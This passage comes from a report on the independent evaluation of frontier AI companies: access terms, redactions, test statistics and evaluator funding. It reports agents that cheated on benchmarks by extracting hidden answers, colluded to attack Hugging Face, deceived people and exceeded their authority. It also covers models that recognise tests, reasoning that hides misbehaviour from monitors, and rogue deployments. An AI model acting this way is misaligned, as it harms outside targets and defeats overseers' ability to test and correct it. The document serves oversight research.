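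The team's size is a separate problem. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind the process. He expects six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. For an earlier study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At that rate, six people could investigate two large questions at a time, which is useful but far short of an audit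 of the whole company.

### OpenAI's approved staff and the attestation rule

OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code and datasets, training records and intermediate checkpoints. OpenAI can withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo will find that promise hard to check because it may not know what OpenAI has left out.

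Apollo can talk only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, so an engineer could not raise a concern through Apollo without OpenAI knowing. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

Apollo cannot publish what approved employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. If it didn't have access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could not publish the account, but it could tell readers that it had asked for an attestation and not received one, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

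The rule has a reasonable purpose, since an employee may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it confirms. But interviews are most valuable when no record exists, and in those cases the rule lets OpenAI decide whether the information comes out. A request for attestation could also reveal who talked, particularly if few people knew about the event. It would be fairer to let Apollo publish an unconfirmed account, labelled as such, alongside OpenAI's response.

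In September Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Von Arx, quoted by Boise State Public Radio, said that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements and the choice of assessors but wrote that the terms do not meet Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI's announcement did not mention the promise and cited the White House Accord, which he thinks the terms may well satisfy. El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad para investigar la subversión de modelos* reports that Apollo itself called the pilot an ambitious first step but has argued that truly independent scrutiny needs employee-level access.

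OpenAI replies that this is a first phase. It told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list. These are fair reasons to start small, but the critics are right about the pledge, because the present terms are not employee-like. Employees do not normally need permission to talk to one another. The announcement of a second phase will make it clearer whether OpenAI is retreating from the pledge or working towards it.

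Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability. It did not say when the pilot would start, but four months from the announcement would end in mid-March 2027. No change to either company's terms was publicly known by early December 2026. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI did publish figures over time on its base models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Outsiders can use these figures to follow OpenAI's progress, but they cannot check the figures without access to the unreleased models.

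### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Developers have good reasons to worry about leaks. Evaluators who work with several companies could carry one company's methods to another, and they are also targets for theft. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that held unreleased models or training methods would have much more to lose.

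Restrictions on how evaluators handle information are the easiest to defend. During the summer review, OpenAI escorted the two researchers and gave them company devices that never left the premises. This was probably inconvenient, but it did not prevent them from reaching any conclusion. Technical methods can also protect both sides. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity test in which the secure computation took just over a minute, and quotes Google DeepMind researchers who say that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Such methods suit tests with fixed questions, but they are much less useful to someone who needs to read through logs and decide what to ask next.

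Privacy is a strong argument for withholding customer data, and little is lost if the evaluator is studying how models behave inside the company. An evaluator who wants to know how often safeguards fail in public use needs evidence from customers' conversations, but anonymised samples might be enough. Legal privilege is harder to work around, because a company that shows its lawyers' advice to outsiders may lose the right to keep it out of court. The exclusion should cover only the advice, not the underlying facts, because otherwise a company could withhold the facts of an incident from an evaluator by having its lawyers investigate it.

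A model's architecture is a valuable trade secret, and evaluators can run many tests without knowing it, but it matters a great deal for claims about detection. If a developer changed the design so that a model did more of its reasoning internally and less in readable text, a monitor that reads the chain of thought would become less useful. An evaluator who did not know about the change might still trust the monitor. Anthropic's practice of sharing such details when the stakes justify it could solve this problem, but Anthropic decides when the stakes are high enough.

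Slack messages contain personal matters as well as commercial secrets, so OpenAI has some reason to keep outsiders from browsing all of them. But it need not exclude every channel, since a team investigating attempted subversion could read just the channels where engineers discuss incidents. The list of approved employees is harder to defend on grounds of secrecy, because the people on it presumably know as many secrets as those left off it, and confidentiality agreements can cover both groups.

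Developers also have good reason to read a report before publication. METR itself considers it very reasonable for them to check for accidental disclosures. If a report describes an unfixed flaw in a monitor, publishing it could help an attacker or a model that reads the report. That is a reason to delay publishing the details until the company has fixed the flaw, but not to let the company veto the report's conclusion.

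### When a redaction empties a finding

The effect of a redaction depends on what it removes. For example, an evaluator might write that a monitor missed 12 of 40 planted acts of sabotage because it did not read the output of a particular tool. If the company removed the tool's name, readers would still know that the monitor had missed 30% of the attempts. If the company removed the numbers, readers would not know whether the monitor had missed a few of the attempts or nearly all of them.

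Many redactions do little harm. Lucas Sato of METR listed what was missing from its 2025 report on GPT-5, including details of a checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said none of it affected the conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review describes every redaction important to these conclusions, so readers know where METR disagreed with Anthropic and what evidence is missing.

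An evaluator who has seen private evidence can also correct a public statement without publishing all of that evidence. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

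Redactions removed much more from the larger study that METR published the same day. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers still learned METR's central estimate, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. But Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of what might slow this progress down. METR reported no clear bottlenecks, and an outside expert who doubts this has little to examine. The loss is greater because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another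 expert might have read it differently.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. The argument is plausible, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead could also make it, and readers cannot tell how much each motive contributed. One remedy would be to let a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, examine the same evidence in confidence and report whether it reached the same conclusion.

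McCandlish also said that this study began before the embedded scheme and is separate from it. The October terms allow redactions only in narrow categories, so METR's embedded team may be able to publish more. That depends largely on what those categories cover. Clubic reports that Anthropic also treats details of training and computing power as commercial secrets.

When a company removes anything from an evaluator's report, the evaluator should be free to say so and to say whether the removal mattered. METR was free to do this in its November reports on Anthropic, but METR and Redwood were not in their summer review at OpenAI. They gave the company a 61-page report, published only a broad summary and could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers of that summary cannot tell whether OpenAI removed anything or how serious it was.

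## Testing a claim and reading the result

An evaluator with good access and the freedom to publish can still reach the wrong conclusion. The test may not measure what the developer claimed, or the evaluator may run it too few times to see a rare failure. The model may also detect the test and behave differently.

### How an evaluation runs

Suppose a developer claims that a model cannot break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Once the terms of the claim are precise, the evaluator must choose tasks that represent it. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine states and the European Union, advises evaluators to inspect the tasks by hand where possible and check their difficulty. If the leading models all score near the top, the task set is "saturated" and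 no longer shows which of them is more capable. The tasks may also have appeared in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. Evaluators can reduce that risk by keeping the questions or answers private.

The evaluator then runs the model inside software usually called a harness or scaffold. The harness gives the model its task, lets it run commands, returns the results and stops it when it reaches its limit on time or text. A capable model can fail for trivial reasons in a poor harness, so evaluators work on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. They reword instructions, add tools, allow more attempts or find ways to reduce refusals.

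When a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, weak elicitation favours the developer, because the model looks safer the less the evaluator tries. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Elicitation can also inflate a score. If the evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt until the model does well on the test tasks, the result may not carry over to other tasks. The Network therefore asks evaluators to record each change, the reason for it and its effect.

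Scoring is easy when a program can check the answer, for example by confirming that the model retrieved a hidden piece of data. For open-ended work, evaluators often have another model grade the answer against a list of criteria. They should compare a sample of its grades with human judgements. The Network wants the same scoring for every model, but it accepts different prompts when the aim is to find the most each model can do.

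Evaluators repeat each task because a model's answers vary, and how they should combine the results depends on the claim being tested. If a model succeeds in 20% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. The 89% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can keep trying, and the 20% for a business that runs the model once per job. However, repetition cannot make up for a narrow choice of tasks. Running 50 tasks 100 times each produces 5,000 results but covers only 50 situations.

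The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expects the Network's guidance to make results from different evaluators easier to compare. The guidance will help least with the hardest safety claims, because the Network limited it to automated tests, mostly of capability. It does not cover agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, a model's tendency to misbehave or the interpretation of results.

### How many clean runs are enough

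Suppose the claim is that a model sabotages its work in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, and the evaluator sees no sabotage at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

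*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

An evaluator with 300 clean runs can support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of "below 1 in 10,000" takes about 30,000 clean runs. A thousand are too few, because a model that fails once in 10,000 tasks on average would produce a thousand clean runs about 90% of the time. If one run fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, so the evaluator needs about 47,000 runs to support the same claim.

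Small failure rates matter because companies run their agents so often. At one failure in 10,000 tasks, a company running a million tasks a day would see about 100 failures daily. But a single run of a hard task can take hours, and few outside evaluators could afford 30,000 of them.

A developer might try to show that unnoticed failures are very rare by multiplying two test results. If 300 runs without a failure suggest that the model fails in fewer than 1 task in 100, and 300 planted failures, all caught, suggest that a monitor misses fewer than 1 failure in 100, then unnoticed failures should occur in fewer than about 1 task in 10,000. This requires only 600 runs, but it assumes that the planted failures resemble the real ones. If the model misbehaves mainly in ways that the monitor misses, the estimated miss rate is wrong and so is the product.

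### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a case in which failures were not rare. AISI staff ran one cyber test 122 times on seven models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the worst episode, an agent proposed a malicious change to the code of a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

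Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. A common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is 122 and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. If someone repeated the exercise many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

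The combined figure covers models with very different rates. Of the ten runs with an incident, nine involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That is 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, with an interval from about 11% to 35%, and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, with an interval from about 0.5% to 15%. The other five models had no such incident in 44 runs between them, which by the rule above is compatible with a rate of up to about 7%.

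All of these intervals assume that the runs were independent, and some were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 unsanctioned actions that AISI counted came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Statisticians adjust for such links by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each linked group and *r* is the correlation within it. AISI's summary does not give either value. If, for illustration, the runs came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the 122 runs would be equivalent to about 33 independent ones, and the interval would widen to roughly 3% to 22%.

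No statistical correction can turn the 8.2% into a rate for ordinary use. AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt falsely implied that the task could not be solved within the rules. Ordinary customers do not use the models under these conditions, so the public rate is probably much lower. But the mistake does not explain every case, because in some runs agents acted this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

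The test itself was a hazard. AISI detected the activity after the fact, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It now plans to monitor evaluations as they run, require a specific reason for allowing internet access, and check that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

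METR's main measure of ability is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is how long a skilled human would need. METR estimates the horizon by running the model on tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its success rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR got three very different estimates from the same runs.

| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
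|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. It thinks the wording of prompts and instructions may affect this rate.

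METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The lowest counts every cheat as a failure, although the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The middle figure leaves the cheats out, which removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. As a result, the upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time human work. The highest figure counts cheats as successes and lies far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. All three depend on how well METR detected the cheating.

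The choice between them depends partly on the claim. An answer the model got by cheating should not count as evidence that it can do a month of engineering work. But someone worried about a model escaping its restrictions should care a good deal that it kept finding exploits, and recording only "failed" would hide that.

METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This conclusion rests more on the developer's evidence than an independent measurement would. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure in newer models.

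### The Frontier Risk Report

Evaluators can depend less on any single score by collecting many kinds of evidence about how a company uses its agents. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR did this at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It studied each company's most capable internal models and received non-public information, including details of how staff used them.

The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that the agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within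 months.

To assess ability, METR used six benchmarks (standard task sets) and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, the skills a rogue deployment would need to survive.

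To assess motive, METR put little weight on tests of a model's tendencies and relied more on real incidents, some of which the companies reported privately. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. This is reassuring only to the extent that the companies would have noticed such a case and told METR. METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but was uneven in quality and had weaknesses.

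METR thinks periodically assessing a whole company is much more promising for this kind of risk than testing one model at release. But an assessment's findings go out of date quickly. The report covered February and March, and by July OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

After an incident, investigators start with a known failure and work back through the records. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

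OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym and intended to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, and only secondarily, if at all, to steal answers. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and METR found that the impossible tasks had driven agents to search widely for ways to cheat. AISI's faulty prompt had created similar pressure.

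The investigators first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set, from a simpler and broader search. To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. They estimated that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if they had traced every message, up to about 3% of all relevant messages could still have come from agents outside the data. Checks like this are useful whenever a company selects the evidence.

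The team of three could not read all the transcripts, which numbered over a thousand and often ran to millions of words or word fragments each. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the team did not catch for some time. For example, one AI analyst reported that an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had deliberately misled it, although it found no specific case of this.

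This reliance on AI weakens some findings more than others. The team could check the number of messages against the underlying files, but its account of why the agents acted depends more on summaries and anecdotes that AI analysts selected, so that account deserves less confidence. METR thinks a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no human team could have covered the material in six days.

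The investigation also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, all of which OpenAI and METR had agreed to exclude. METR has separately called for root-cause investigations that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

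### Models that recognise a test

In 2025, Apollo measured GPT-5's awareness of being tested. Such awareness is no longer unusual. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote in an open statement, which NPR quoted, that evaluators were losing the ability to test models that believe nobody is watching.

Test results can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of tests. It would misbehave in only 0.1% of test runs. An evaluator who ran 300 tests would find no misbehaviour about 74% of the time and would then report an upper bound of 1%, which is half the true rate. More runs of the same test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

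Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that treats its surroundings as a game may attack a target because it assumes no real person will suffer. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that their actions were real, and its evidence so far is mixed. If the agents thought the scenario was fictional, the incident is weaker evidence of malice than it first appears, though they tried to deceive a real maintainer in either case.

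Evaluators can remove obvious signs of a test, such as implausible names or tasks that no customer would set, and compare runs where the model mentions being tested with runs where it doesn't. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Records of the model's ordinary work for company staff avoid much of this problem because ordinary work gives the model less reason to suspect a test. They also cover situations that evaluators would not think to build. However, these records are held inside the company, and a model may still be careful if it can tell from its context that the company monitors it.

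### Reasoning that reveals less

In the Hugging Face case, investigators could read the agents' reasons for joining an attack the agents recognised as outside their task. Investigators would lose this evidence if models stopped writing down their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it.

If a developer penalises a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat less, or to cheat without mentioning it. A new design could also let a model do long reasoning internally. METR looked into both possibilities for its May report. Information about the models' architecture showed that none of the four companies' most capable models could reason through many steps without writing them out, and the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. METR also tested models on four benchmarks without letting them reason in writing.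 If a model needs written steps to do well on hard tasks, a monitor that reads them has a better chance of seeing how it reached its answer. METR concluded that monitoring this reasoning was likely to work, but the conclusion applies to the models of early 2026. OpenAI's later experience with Astra, whose reasoning usually gave no obvious sign that it was underperforming, is a reason for more caution.

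This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If a future model showed far fewer such faults, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. The argument is reasonable, but a developer could object that it counts both good and bad behaviour against the model. Answering that objection requires finding out why the faults disappeared. If training records show that the developer repaired the tasks that had rewarded cheating, the improvement is more believable than if the developer had penalised suspicious wording in the chain of thought.

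### What a report should state about its limits

Readers need to know exactly which model the evaluator tested, with which tools and safeguards, and how much effort went into elicitation. Without those details, "the model failed the task" could mean that the model is weak or that the evaluator rushed the test. The report should also give the number of runs and failures, explain any links between runs, and state the largest failure rate consistent with the data. When the result depends on a choice about scoring, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, the evaluator should publish the result under each reasonable choice.

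Evaluators should describe what they did not examine as prominently as what they did. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) do this in the opening lines of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, where they explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, that their review was relatively lightweight, and that Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. Readers can tell at once that the review checked the company's reasoning and involved no new tests.

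When the company has removed evidence, a table can show readers what is missing. In its November study of Anthropic's research, METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. If AI did much of the analysis, readers need to know which model did it, what people checked by hand and what errors they found.

Evaluators should also disclose pressures on their own judgement. In its Hugging Face report, METR wrote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this had affected decisions about drafting and redaction. METR stands by its substantive claims, but the disclosure gives readers a reason to treat the report's tone and emphasis more cautiously than its counts.

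## Who appoints, pays and obliges the verifier

OpenAI did not have to invite anyone, so METR worried about discouraging future invitations. Even an honest evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt when a finding depends on judgement. Fees and job offers can add to the pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

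### How client money bends an audit

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the US energy company Enron and also sold it consulting services. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Enron collapsed in 2001, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. The article is an opinion piece and simplifies a complicated case, but it also cites research which found that such incentives systematically bias financial audits in management's favour.

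The audit fee alone gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy, and the consulting work roughly doubled the income it could lose. In 2002 the US Congress barred auditors of listed companies from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also required a committee of each company's independent directors to choose the auditor, and set up a board to inspect auditors. Listed companies still pay for their own audits. No comparable set of rules applies to evaluators of frontier AI.

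In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company. Accenture also has a business arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to large companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest. If Accenture published a harsh finding, it would risk losing that business as well as the evaluation work, though nothing suggests that it has softened a finding.

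An evaluator can have a conflict of interest without receiving a fee. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. Its staff might also want to work for a developer later, or might still own shares from an earlier job at one. Koivula and Tlaie note that employees of AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time.

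Evaluators cannot easily avoid hiring from developers, because few other people have worked on a frontier training run. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Evaluators would lose a lot of expertise if they were banned from hiring such people. They would lose much less if anyone with shares in a company were kept off the team that assesses it, and if evaluators had to wait before taking a job there.

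### Four ways to pay

The sector is small but growing quickly. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, compared with the $13.6 million it received in all of 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable, since donors may pay a commitment over several years. Hiring is now a constraint as well as money. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. Barnes explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier developers, so it has to compete with those companies on pay.

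The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay a fee. Vals AI, a company founded in 2024, charges developers to test their models on private tasks in law, finance, software and other fields. According to Inc. Russia, its co-founder Rayan Krishnan compares this to a student paying to sit the SAT, the US university entrance test. But an AI developer can often take its money to a more generous examiner. Many students cannot, because universities ask for the SAT, so its publisher can give low marks without losing their fees. Developer fees have the advantage of growing with demand, and Vals has expanded its staff from 8 to 25 in less than a year.

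METR relies on donations instead. Its policy in *About METR* also rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This removes the developer's financial hold over METR, apart from the free model access the developer provides. But many of METR's donors presumably give because they think AI is dangerous, and an evaluator with such donors may feel some pressure to find danger. Donors can also leave gaps, for example by paying for research on loss of control while neglecting more ordinary harms. In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie called philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient. METR's recent fundraising success weakens the claim that it is insufficient for METR, but not for smaller evaluators.

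Companies could also pay into a common fund. In 1865, after a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person, more than 20 German businessmen set up a similar arrangement, an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It became the first of the TÜV bodies, which now inspect products including cars and medical devices. No single boiler owner could cut off the inspector's income, and members had a reason to want strict inspections because they shared the cost of accidents.

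Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and they estimate that the largest companies would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them, and assessors would rotate after a set period. Five companies contributing $50 million each would provide $250 million a year, enough to support several organisations of METR's size. Companies could stop contributing to a voluntary fund after a bad report, so the fund would be far more secure if the law required contributions. Companies would still have some influence through the fund's board, but much less than when each one hires its own assessor.

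Governments already pay for some of this work. The UK AI Security Institute helps fund METR, and the European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Union, pays METR for technical help with assessing loss of control. A publicly funded evaluator doesn't need money from the companies it evaluates, but it depends on a ministry that may want those companies to invest. Some organisations have mixed funding. Epoch AI's *support us* states that the research group gets most of its funding from grants and donations but also receives money from large AI companies and government agencies.

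A compulsory fund seems the best way to pay for routine audits, because it would grow with the industry and separate payment from the choice of auditor. Donations would still be valuable for investigating questions that neither companies nor governments want asked.

### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter on what would make such evaluations credible. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Other signatories work at METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which would benefit from better terms for evaluators. All signed in a personal capacity.

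The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators control what they publish, and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. No frontier company owns or governs them, does other significant business with them, or makes payment depend on their findings.
2. Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
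3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak freely to the company's board. The company can redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. The company does not retaliate over unflattering findings. Evaluators have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that would survive a dispute.
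5. Evaluators get the access that senior staff doing comparable risk work have, including private conversations with employees. The exceptions protect sensitive data of customers and other outsiders.

By these standards Accenture's position at Anthropic looks doubtful, since its other business with the company could well count as significant. OpenAI's November terms don't meet the fifth condition because Apollo can interview only approved staff. The letter's signatories don't ask for anyone other than the developer to choose the evaluator, so a company could meet all five conditions and still pass over the organisations it expected to be most critical. The second condition reduces this risk, since it's harder to find several compliant evaluators than one. The signatories want such conditions to become standardised and enforceable.

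### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs employees to feel safe talking to it. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes the company as saying they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In posts collected in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, but did not tell him what he had said wrong or when, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes OpenAI really dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents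 think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing. Wang wrote that employees would now expect to lose their jobs if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies urging the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

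OpenAI answered the next day in a statement that appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. It denied dismissing the researchers for raising concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that reason. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and did not want to argue in public about individual employees.

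Outsiders cannot tell who is right. Korbak's job required him to give METR information that was not public, so the dispute is probably about which information OpenAI had authorised him to share, and neither side has published that. OpenAI may well have found a real violation, but employees who do not know what they may share will probably tell evaluators less than they are allowed to. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones.

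Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The agreements of 16 November suggest otherwise, since METR is one of the four assessors. But the tight rules on Apollo's contact with staff suggest that OpenAI is still wary of staff talking to assessors. A neutral party could examine the evidence in confidence and report whether the three had broken a clear rule. That would reassure employees more than another statement from either side.

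### Laws, bills and promises

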